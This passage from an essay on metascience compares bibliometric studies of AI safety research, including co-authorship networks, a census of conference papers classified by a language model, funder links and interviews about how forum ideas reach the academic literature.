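0.30 × 23.6% + 0.20 × 15.0% + 0.50 × 16.9% ≈ 18.5%

The published benchmark is three points higher, most likely because the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have written more papers and so can reach more people. If so, most of the 4.6-point gap between 21.5% and 16.9% reflects how much people publish, and only about 1.6 points reflect their field.

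Homophily is the best supported of the three headline results. Safety and ethics authors probably write together less than chance would predict, but the size of the effect will remain unknown until someone repeats the calculation with labels that don't come from the shared papers. There also seems to be a real but small shortage of short connections between the groups, which fades by the seventh hop. The concentration of paths on a few brokers is mostly a general feature of the network, and the published figures don't support the claim of special fragility.

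### A network of 200 hand-picked papers

For the second study, by contrast, doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, including Anna Thieser, picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students posted their first results on LessWrong and asked readers to check the list of papers.

The students joined every pair of authors who shared a paper and gave each tie a weight that falls as the number of authors rises, so that papers with very long author lists would not swamp the rest. They called this Newman's weighting, but their formula differs from the one in his 2000 paper. For a paper with n authors:

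- weight in Newman's paper = 1 / (n − 1)
- weight in the Columbia network = 1 / √(n − 1)

On a paper with ten authors, each tie has a weight of 0.11 under the original formula and 0.33 under the students' formula. An author's ties from one paper add up to 1 under the original formula, however many authors the paper has. Under the students' formula, they add up to 3 for a ten-author paper and 10 for a 101-author paper. Long author lists therefore keep much of their influence in this network, where the average paper has at least nine authors.

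More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of shared papers links any two of them. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community. The figure is a little above the 80% to 90% of scientists that Newman found in such a component in most of his databases. It is partly a result of the method, because the students found some of the papers by searching for prominent researchers on Google Scholar, and papers by the same person are automatically connected.

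The students found that fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but that these people made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. Most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students concluded that such people hold the field together, and compared AI safety to a trading zone where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power without giving up their independence. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology meeting in August 2026, appears to describe the same network and says that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial worlds.

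Some of this pattern would arise automatically, because only people with at least two papers can have a betweenness above zero or different affiliations on different papers. The co-authors of someone with a single paper are already tied to one another, so no shortest path needs to go through that person. A fair comparison would compare the movers with people who have the same number of papers but kept one affiliation. The students' post doesn't include this comparison, though they may still make it.

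They also drew a network of institutions. A shared paper counted for more if it involved several people on each side:

weight = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

Five authors from each of two institutions give the link between them a weight of ln 26, or 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give ln 10, or 2.3. Elite universities ranked highest by eigenvector centrality, which rates an institution highly if its partners are well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower. The students inferred that the companies are more insular than universities and non-profits.

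This seems plausible, since a paper written entirely inside a company adds no ties to other organizations. The companies don't necessarily matter less to the field, because this kind of centrality depends on joint papers, and a company could shape everyone's research with papers it wrote alone.

### Objections to the choice of papers

The students wanted their list to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers and added others they found through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They then checked the list against LessWrong's "Best Of" selection on AI safety, reading recommendations from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

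Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research fellowship programme MATS, thought that 200 papers was far too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and he estimated that it and similar programmes had contributed to 400 to 500 in total, many of which would be missing from the list. Kidd has an interest in seeing fellowship papers counted, but he also made a point about affiliations that doesn't depend on counting them. Fellowship programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this was a risk and added that fellows might give their graduate programme as their affiliation. They said they would check how many authors with several affiliations had fellowship connections.

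The LessWrong user josh l objected that the list reflects what a few forums, teachers and institutions treat as canon, and argued that the students should say so openly because it shapes their conclusions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the 200 papers on the list, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Even after strict filtering for relevance, these would be a much larger and quite possibly different population.

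Thieser replied that every purposive sample is opinionated, which was why they had asked for comments, and invited suggestions for other people and institutions to include. The students had considered quantitative criteria but feared that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field, an understandable worry after the problems with keywords in *Mind the Gap!*. They promised to repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective set of papers. They also want to compare the results with those from another field, perhaps research on making AI systems more capable, to see whether their findings are specific to safety.

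A larger list would probably change the results, though how much is an open question. In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets varied the boundary of a scientific collaboration network and found that leaving out people or papers could dramatically alter the statistics of the whole network. The Columbia students stress the size of the main component and the rankings by centrality, which are the results that depend most on the boundary.

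One reader, josh l, also suggested analysing citations. Thieser replied that the students had seriously considered this but found no convincing way to do it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and it's difficult to correct for this in a fast-moving field where so much work appears in posts and preprints. People also cite work to praise it, criticise it or merely be polite, whereas co-authors have publicly acknowledged working together. Her last reason was that the project is about the structure of collaboration, not influence.

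### Little evidence of change over time

Neither network can show whether the field has become more or less divided since 2020. Roytburg and Miller combine six years of papers in one network, so a collaboration from 2020 counts the same as one from 2025. The Columbia network combines eleven years in the same way. It shows that individual researchers moved between universities and companies, but not whether such moves have become more common.

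Of the two studies, only *Mind the Gap!* includes data over time, in a chart of papers per year in its published version. The corpus has 510 papers from 2020, 667 from 2021, 938 from 2022, 1,181 from 2023, 1,871 from 2024 and 1,275 from 2025. The drop in 2025 means little because that year's count excludes NeurIPS and ICML. Combined output on safety and ethics nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2024, while the conferences themselves were growing fast.

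A simple remedy would be to build one network from papers published from 2020 to 2022 and another from papers published from 2023 to 2025, using the same venues for both. Author lists may have grown longer, and longer lists create more ties, so the analyst would have to compare each network with its own null model.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measures how similar AI safety and AI ethics papers are each year. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, using an embedding of each title and abstract and averaging the similarity of all safety–ethics pairs from the same year. The two literatures have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper.

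This could happen without any new collaboration, for instance if both groups began writing about large language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that researchers who use AI tools to write may be producing similar prose. The make-up of the safety corpus may also have contributed. It combines 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 that they collected mostly from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers, and the mix may differ from year to year. Still, growing similarity in subject matter fits poorly with a widening schism.

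### Forum authors in a co-authorship network

Both studies group researchers by categories that have little to do with the forums. A "safety" author in *Mind the Gap!* may use the Alignment Forum regularly or may never have heard of it. High homophily among safety and ethics researchers would be compatible with safety researchers taking all or none of their ideas from LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that co-authorship misses the kind of passive influence that citations can record.

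In the invented example from the start, a network limited to conference papers would drop the two forum posts and the preprint that cited them. Its only tie would be between Ana and Emil, who wrote one of the papers together. Farah, who wrote the other paper alone, would have no ties, even if she had taken her main idea from the preprint and so indirectly from the forum.

Another problem with the Columbia network is that its papers were selected partly through the forums. If well-known forum authors turned out to be central, this might only show that forum readers had recommended their papers. The list could help show how people close to the forums see the field, but it isn't independent evidence of the forums' influence on it.

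A co-authorship network could come closer to showing how far research draws on the forums if it marked the people who write on them. An analyst could match Alignment Forum members to conference-paper authors and count the co-authorship links separating them from everyone else who works on a topic such as deceptive AI systems. The analyst would also need a comparison group of equally prolific authors who don't post, since people with many papers are close to almost everybody in the network. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because some members work at large companies such as DeepMind, where they write papers with colleagues on subjects that may never have come up on the forum.

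## Censuses of conference papers, organisations and funders

A co-authorship network shows who works together but not who funds the work. Some funders and research organisations in AI safety have close ties to the community around the forums, so their names on conference papers could hint at how much research comes from that community. The best data on these names come from a census of conference papers posted on LessWrong in July 2026. The 8.3% figure given earlier for safety's share of papers accepted in 2026 comes from the same census.

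### How a language model sorted 55,794 papers

The team collected every main-conference paper that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The analysis had three steps:

1. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.
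2. Each safety paper got one of 17 subjects, such as interpretability, and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.
3. A program searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

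| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the conferences grew a little more than fourfold, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. The three conferences have similar shares, so the missing NeurIPS papers probably don't affect the 2026 figure much.

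Some of this growth may come from the definition, which was written with today's language models in mind and makes earlier safety research look scarcer than it seemed at the time. The safety class is meant for work on advanced systems and misalignment, and the model put only 105 papers from 2020 to 2022 in it. Toner and Acharya had already found more than 6,000 papers in their robustness clusters, mostly about adversarial examples. Many of those appeared outside the three conferences, but the conferences surely accepted a good number, and the model probably classified most of them under reliability.

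The model was also given only authors' own descriptions of their work. If two groups run the same experiment and only one mentions misalignment in the abstract, the model may count only that group's paper. Authors have had more reason to mention safety since ChatGPT appeared, so a change in wording could also explain part of the rise.

The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, but no comparison with human labels. The nearest thing to a check is *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers from ten venues. Its figures are 1.5% for 2023, 4.0% for 2024 and 6.4% for 2025, very close to those in the July census. It kept doubtful papers in a first screening, then cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 in a stricter second reading.

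A model from a different family repeated the labelling on a sample. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep as safety or ethics papers (a kappa of 0.89), but only moderately on whether the subject was central enough to the paper (0.46). One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original label in 96 cases.

The two censuses aren't independent, though. Both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Their agreement is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one team's prompt, but it can't show whether the shared definition is sensible.

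### Two accounts of how the subjects changed

Interpretability is the largest subject over the whole period of the July census, with 657 papers (28%). It is followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. At the start of the period there were almost no papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities (55 in total), monitoring (53), or scheming and deception (34).

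*Whose Safety?* describes nearly the opposite change, from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them, probably because it defines safety differently. It classes the robustness of image classifiers as reliability rather than safety, but counts interpretability as safety even in toy models. This excludes most of the early work on adversarial images, so interpretability would dominate the early years and attacks on language models would look like a new development. Both accounts rest on few early papers. The July census has 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and *Whose Safety?* has 160.

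Agent foundations, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) are familiar subjects on the Alignment Forum. Together they account for 75 papers in the July census, or 3% of the safety papers. This share does not measure the forums' contribution, partly because the census assigns each paper only one subject. A paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may well be counted under interpretability. The census also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, where the team believes a large part of safety research appears.

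### Links to safety organisations and funders

The team could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers. About 600 of these (26%) had a verified link to an organisation or funder on the team's list.

The fellowship programme MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The companies are well ahead when papers are counted by any affiliation, with Google DeepMind on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

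The rules for choosing a lead organisation explain much of the difference. A company counts as the lead only if its own people led the paper, but a fellowship programme can count even if only the acknowledgements mention it. The team also admits that its classifier was lenient with non-commercial organisations and credited Mila with some papers that had a co-author or mentor from there. The top three could easily change under another rule.

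MATS is credited with 48 papers, but it has contributed to about 185 by Ryan Kidd's count. The rest presumably appeared elsewhere, did not pass review at these conferences, or were led by another organisation.

Authors credited Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder, but still in only 120 papers, about 5% of the safety papers with a full text. They credited the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement, in ten papers and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, in eight.

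The share of papers with any link has fallen steeply, from 5 of 9 in 2019 (56%) to 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). The first figure is almost worthless as a baseline, because two fewer linked papers would have made it 33% and two more would have made it 78%. A sturdier comparison uses the totals. Taking the 2026 papers away from the 600 leaves about 450 linked papers among roughly 1,330 from 2019 to 2025, or about a third:

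(600 − 150) / (2,283 − 954) = 450 / 1,329 ≈ 34%

The share in 2026 was therefore about half the share for the previous seven years combined. The team calls the share "slightly shrinking", which understates the fall. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the number without a link rose from 4 to 804. Most of the growth came from people outside the listed organisations.

These figures are lower bounds. The search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements, so it would miss, for example, a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The team estimates the search missed around 10% of the affiliations with organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%.

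The list of names is a bigger worry, since the program couldn't find an organisation that wasn't on it. If newer organisations are more likely to be missing from the list, the 2026 figure is more of an underestimate than the earlier ones, and part of the apparent decline isn't real. A university researcher who has posted on the Alignment Forum for years, but has no grant from a listed funder, would also count as having no link.

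More complete funding data still wouldn't show where the ideas came from. Toner and Acharya based their three areas of safety research partly on the topics listed for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. A fellow could thank Open Philanthropy in a paper on adversarial images, a subject with its own origins in machine learning, without drawing on LessWrong at all. And a student with no such funding could take a whole research problem from a preprint that began as a forum post. An affiliation with DeepMind is an even weaker sign of a tie to the forums, since only some DeepMind researchers belong to the Alignment Forum.

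The decline in linked papers makes it less likely that safety research at conferences is mainly the work of a small community and its donors. If it were, that community's organisations should appear on more than a sixth of the papers, even if many links were missed. The ideas could still have spread beyond the people who first worked on them.

### Why estimates of safety's share differ

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research range from under 1% to over 8%. They don't all measure the same thing, though people sometimes quote them as if they did.

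| Source | Corpus | What counts as safety | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Over 1.9 million papers in AI clusters | All papers in eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Up to about 2020 | 0.8% |
| ETO, 2025 edition | AI articles in English from many databases | Broad, including bias, robustness and explainability | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, 2026 edition | The same | The same | 2019–2024 | About 2.8% (calculated) |
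| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve venues | Papers with safety keywords and no ethics keywords, checked by a language model | 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 papers from ten venues | Narrow, centred on advanced systems | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| July 2026 census | 55,794 papers from three conferences | Narrow, centred on advanced systems | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |

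The newer ETO figure of 2.8% is a rough calculation. ETO reported nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of all AI research, which implies a total of around two million articles, of which roughly 56,000 are about safety. Rounding in the published percentages could account for most of the apparent rise from 2%.

The choice of years is the main reason the two figures differ. For 2020–2025 alone, the July census has 1,320 safety papers among 41,114, or 3.2%, almost the same share as in *Whose Safety?*. Its overall figure is a percentage point higher because it also includes 2026, which has many more safety papers, and 2019, which has few papers in total and hardly any on safety.

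Roytburg and Miller's 2.8% is harder to compare. Their keywords are broader, covering subjects such as out-of-distribution inputs and explainability, which should make the share higher. But their data lack the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, when safety was growing fastest. Leaving the same papers out of the July census lowers its 2020–2025 share from 3.2% to about 2.5%, assuming that ICLR had the average share in 2025. Counting Roytburg and Miller's 609 mixed papers as safety would raise their figure to 3.4%. They also included workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials from the proceedings, and it's unclear whether that raises or lowers the share.

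*Whose Safety?* makes it possible to estimate the effect of the definition, because it classified ethics papers as well. Its corpus contains 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, most of which would probably count as safety under the definition that ETO uses. Adding them nearly doubles the share:

(2,182 + 1,778) / 69,290 = 5.7%

The venue appears to matter about as much as the definition. This partly broadened definition gives 5.7% at selective conferences, while ETO's full definition gives between 2% and 3% across all AI research. The gap would be wider if the conference figure included the papers on reliability and explainability, many of which ETO would count. The years don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are large enough to explain how a broad definition can produce a smaller number than a narrow one.

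Differences between rows, such as that between Toner and Acharya's 0.8% and the census's 8.3%, therefore reflect changes in definition and venue as well as real growth.

### Searching for the words "AI safety"

Researchers who can't classify every paper often search a database for a phrase instead. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025), Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 608 documents, the oldest a 1995 article called "Safe AI—is this possible?". Nearly a third were from 2024.

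Their search missed most of the conference research. It found 17 NeurIPS papers, whereas applying the July census's yearly shares to the number of papers NeurIPS accepted gives about 270 for 2020 to 2024. Researchers can describe work on the inner workings of a language model without writing "AI safety" in the abstract. The search also included unrelated work, such as a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries, which is among the 20 most-cited documents.

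The phrase favours people who write about AI safety as a topic. *Philosophical Studies* supplied 12 documents, more than the eight from the series that publishes ICML's proceedings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about risks from advanced AI, wrote or co-wrote 25. That puts Louisville level with Oxford as the most productive institution, though Louisville's engineering school also appears further down the list as a separate institution.

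"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" isn't among the most-cited documents in Azmi and colleagues' study, presumably because it's a preprint and Scopus covers mainly journals, books and conferences. Its absence distorts the picture of influence, since it has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of sources, while all 608 documents together have 3,971 in Scopus. Azmi and colleagues also give their total as 6,071 in one place, but only 3,971 fits their average of 6.53 citations per document.

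An older study shows how much a longer list of search terms can change the results. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, ran 13 searches in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. One search used the same two phrases as Azmi and colleagues, and the others covered subjects such as adversarial examples, reward hacking, corrigibility, fairness and explainability.

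For the years up to 2019, Azmi and colleagues found 74 documents. Juric and colleagues found 249 articles in a single journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*. Juric and colleagues accepted, for example, anything that contained both "interpretable" and "artificial intelligence". Most of their searches covered all fields of a record, which in Scopus includes the reference list, so a paper could qualify because of a title it cited. They adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but they counted work on explainable software as relevant, and that work is very different from the arguments on LessWrong. Decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the most common techniques in their corpus.

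Juric and colleagues acknowledged that they had missed a considerable amount of interesting research, which never reached peer-reviewed outlets and appeared at best as preprints, or otherwise on blogs and in the comments below them. They worried that this made people more likely to reinvent ideas. They also noted that MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, had decided to keep most of its work unpublished. Their corpus therefore couldn't show how much conference research drew on these sources, although they clearly thought the sources mattered.

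The leading organisations in three of these corpora have little in common:

| Corpus | Leading organisations, with number of papers |
|---|---|
| July 2026 census, by lead organisation | MATS (48), Mila (46), Google DeepMind (42) |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Carnegie Mellon University (646), Tsinghua University (588), Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) |
| Azmi and colleagues, 1995–2025 | University of Louisville (25), University of Oxford (25), Carnegie Mellon University (17) |

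The program searched only for safety organisations that the team had selected beforehand, so Carnegie Mellon could not have led the first list unless the team had included it. A reader who saw only that list might think that the field revolved around a fellowship programme with ties to the forums. ETO's list makes the field look like an ordinary branch of computer science.

### A database grown from 350 papers

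The 2026 database for which Claude read and summarised the papers started with about 350 papers. Any paper added later had to cite at least three of those. This second step did not use keywords, so it can find relevant papers that never use the expected words.

Inclusion depends heavily on the 350 starting papers. A conference paper that cites two of them and five LessWrong posts is left out, while one that cites three of them and no posts can be included. This puts papers that rely on the forums at a disadvantage unless they also cite enough of the starting papers, and a new line of research with its own small literature could be missing altogether.

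Few posts can enter the database this way, because posts usually have links instead of a reference list that citation software can process. The author's first search found only a couple. A commenter pointed out that the database also lacked interpretability research published on two specialist websites. The author had missed two papers from one site because their arXiv versions had almost no citations, and had nothing from the other.

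The method would also distort any citation map based on the database. Every paper added in the second step cites at least three of the same 350 works, so these papers will tend to share references. Bibliographic coupling, which counts shared references, would therefore make the field look more tightly connected than it is. The starting papers would also look central, because the second step selected papers that cite them.

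### How visible the forums can be in each corpus

Peer-reviewed papers or database records were reasonable sources for these teams' questions, which were not about the forums. The teams did not set out to exclude the forums from the history of AI safety, but their choice of sources limited what anyone could learn about the forums from the results.

| Corpus | What gets a document in | Forum posts included | Citations to forum posts |
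|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 census | Acceptance at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | None | In the full texts, but not counted |
| ETO's articles | A record in a scholarly database | Practically none | Missing from the citation links |
| Scopus phrase search | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords | None | Searchable in Scopus, but not counted |
| Database grown by citation | At least three references to the starting papers | A few from the first search | Not used to select papers |

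Because of how they were designed, most of these corpora would contain hardly any trace of LessWrong even if the field had taken all its ideas from the site. A low number of posts in the data is therefore not evidence that the forums had little influence. The choice of keywords also affects the results, since a search for terms like "corrigibility" or "wireheading" will bring in more authors who know the forums' vocabulary than a search for "robustness" and "explainability".

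The July census is the easiest to extend. Its team has suggested adding forum posts and checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent work. A simpler addition would be to search the 2,300 full texts for the two forums' web addresses. This would produce the first published rate of forum citations in peer-reviewed safety papers. The rate for the 600 papers with a link to a safety organisation could then be compared with the rate for the other 1,700. If the linked papers cited the forums much more often, affiliation would be a useful, though imperfect, sign of contact with forum writing. If the two rates were about the same, the decline in linked papers would be very weak evidence about the forums.

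## Fieldwork and researchers' own accounts

Affiliations and acknowledgements reveal little about what researchers read as students or learned from mentors. Social scientists and journalists have asked some AI safety researchers about this, and other researchers have described their habits on LessWrong.

### The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe

The main field study is the 2024 paper by Ahmed and colleagues. They began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruist causes. Ahmed had come across the people involved during her doctorate at Berkeley. She told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she had seen them as a tight cluster outside the mainstream and wondered how far the new money would spread their ideas.

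The paper argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. To find out how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and maintain that community, the team studied four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper that proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes Ahmed and colleagues' study as an ethnography. According to the paper, they found a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and whose close networks and shared jargon give it influence but could also make its members think alike.

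The same group began a second project, on what alignment researchers do at work, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Ahmed's public remarks about her interviews may draw on both projects.

### How forum ideas are supposed to reach papers

Ahmed and colleagues claim that the community's influence spreads mainly through its members. Those members have moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and the paper argues that this ensures their continued input into debates about AI.

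The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people discuss the future of AI. The student later takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers posted on the forums. Ahmed and colleagues say that this approximates a real career path. If the student went on to publish a conference paper, the motivation for it might have come entirely from the forums, even if the paper never cited them.

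In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people in the AI safety community post research that nobody has peer-reviewed, and that others quickly build on it because they think the problem is urgent. She said many newcomers had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and came to the community by reading blogs and a small canon of books by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

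This is good evidence about what draws people into the field, but much weaker evidence about what their papers depend on. The example of an imaginary student illustrates a route without showing how many researchers took it. The canon also complicates the case for the forums' influence, since a researcher who got the idea of dangerous superintelligence from Bostrom's book might have got it without LessWrong.

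Some of Ahmed's own observations suggest that the community's boundaries are unclear. She told Hendrix that computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to buy time away from teaching and regarded the money as just another grant. On Overthink, she said that most of her interviewees were very earnest, but not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Others wore the movement's merchandise while insisting that they merely liked the community. These observations are slightly at odds with "clearly defined shared values", and they mean that taking the money or attending the events is weak evidence that someone holds the ideas.

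Ahmed is also a critic of the field she studies. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she called its ideas "pretty niche" and objected that work inspired by artificial general intelligence gets far more funding than work on everyday harms. The 2024 paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about ideology and power in AI. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to get published, and that contributors had reviewed one another's work in a deliberately supportive way. The editors thought earlier reviewers had been unfair to call some of the papers too negative or too sweeping. Contributors who shared the issue's concerns were probably less likely than a forum regular to challenge the idea of a single community, though none of this makes the observations wrong.

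### A survey with 22 respondents

In March 2022, a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start safety research, surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked, including where they published, to help plan software tools for the field. About half of the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main platform, as jacquesthibs reported in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (2022). A later LessWrong post repeated the figure without the sample size, in an argument that publishing in one place might make safety researchers think alike.

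The survey had 22 respondents, and not all of them answered every question. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 22 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 69%. This sample wasn't random, because the team recruited respondents through a LessWrong post, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. The post invited "established or prospective" researchers, so some respondents may have published nothing yet. The same question sent to researchers who publish on adversarial examples at ICLR could easily have produced a figure near zero.

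In their written answers, respondents most often named conversation as the source of their insights, ahead of reading. One described turning remarks from conversations into notes and then into an Alignment Forum post, partly so that somebody else could develop the idea. Another read the leading theorists on the two forums, worked out how each of them thinks, tried this understanding out on colleagues and checked it against new results in machine learning.

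A conference paper by that second respondent might draw heavily on forum writing without there being a particular post to cite. The respondent's answer shows that researchers can leave the forums' influence uncited without hiding a source, but it is unknown how many work this way.

### The 2023 argument about conferences

The fullest discussion of why safety researchers avoid conferences took place on LessWrong in 2023. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, started it with a short dialogue based on conversations from the year before. He had urged people outside universities and the big AI companies to write up their work for machine learning venues. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed them, they said they didn't know how to write such papers and were too busy to learn.

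Krueger called the dialogue a stylised account of a few conversations, but Transformer later presented the dialogue's reasons as those that non-academic researchers "tend to list" when asked, which makes them sound like a survey result.

Krueger concluded that funders should require work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a moat, because newcomers have to approach the people who already know the subject and nobody with more experience demolishes the work. Several readers disagreed, pointing out that forum posts are free to read while many journals charge for access, and that someone who only posts an idea risks having an academic publish it and take the credit. They thought the researchers simply decided publishing wasn't worth the effort. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, but that incentives can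 matter even when people are unaware of them.

The most developed case for forum posts came from a commenter who worked on neuroscience and alignment. The commenter distinguished between working things out, explaining them to others worried about catastrophic risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. For some projects, the commenter argued, preparing a conference paper could cut progress on the first two by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to work on. Explaining ideas to machine learning researchers would continue anyway, because academics such as Krueger did it all the time. Good ideas would "trickle out" through these academics, or through machine learning researchers who learned enough jargon to read the posts.

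If the commenter was right, a few academics familiar with both the forums and academic research would bring forum ideas into the literature, and later authors would cite those academics instead of the posts. But this was a prediction, and the commenter gave no example of an idea that had entered the literature this way.

A commenter who wrote for both forums and journals argued for publishing papers. They said that writing for peer review had forced them to think more clearly, and that forum authors could easily believe they had made progress when reviewers would reject the work as incomplete or as a repeat of existing research. They also argued that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Someone who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong preferred the forum, where comments arrive much faster than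 reviews and everyone can read them.

One contributor, who worked in mainstream machine learning research, often found forum writing harder to understand than academic papers and had heard the same from colleagues. Another had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, and others said the text had too little connection to code and mathematics for them to judge whether it was even wrong.

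At least some machine learning researchers tried to read the forum posts and gave up. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against the simplest account of the forums' influence, in which conference authors read the posts without citing them. Habits may have changed since. A later comment on Krueger's post reported significant movement towards academic publication over the previous two years.

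### Transformer's interviews

Transformer's article on insularity draws on interviews with seven people: Krueger, the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, four people who work at or run independent research groups, and an anonymous former OpenAI employee. Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder, is also a large funder of AI safety and has made more than $205 million in grants related to transformative AI since January 2024. The article criticises the field this money supports, so it shows no obvious bias in the funder's favour. The choice of interviewees matters more, because only two of the seven are academics and the article doesn't present any of them as a typical conference author.

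Several interviewees explained why safety research appears outside conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Alex Altair, who had recently hired for a new research team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers, so personal contact is probably one way ideas spread.

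The article also says many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings for their decision to join the field. It doesn't name or count them, so the claim adds little to Open Philanthropy's survey.

Saphra compared academics' earlier distrust of alignment to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but said the subject is now extremely popular with students. In a 2024 paper that the article quotes, she and Sarah Wiegreffe described how researchers in natural language processing came to embrace mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Students needed advisers, and funders needed people to give grants to. An academic could therefore write a paper that depended on the safety community's money and students but took all its methods from older work on language processing.

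Ideas that appear to come from the safety community can also be older. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream venues. A participant in the 2023 exchange made a similar complaint about LessWrong discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. An analyst who knew only part of the older literature could easily conclude that the forums came first.

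The former OpenAI employee described a large group of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said that researchers sometimes avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. If this account is accurate, papers from companies don't fully show what their researchers find important, whether or not those interests came from a forum.

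### Researchers who reject the picture of a closed community

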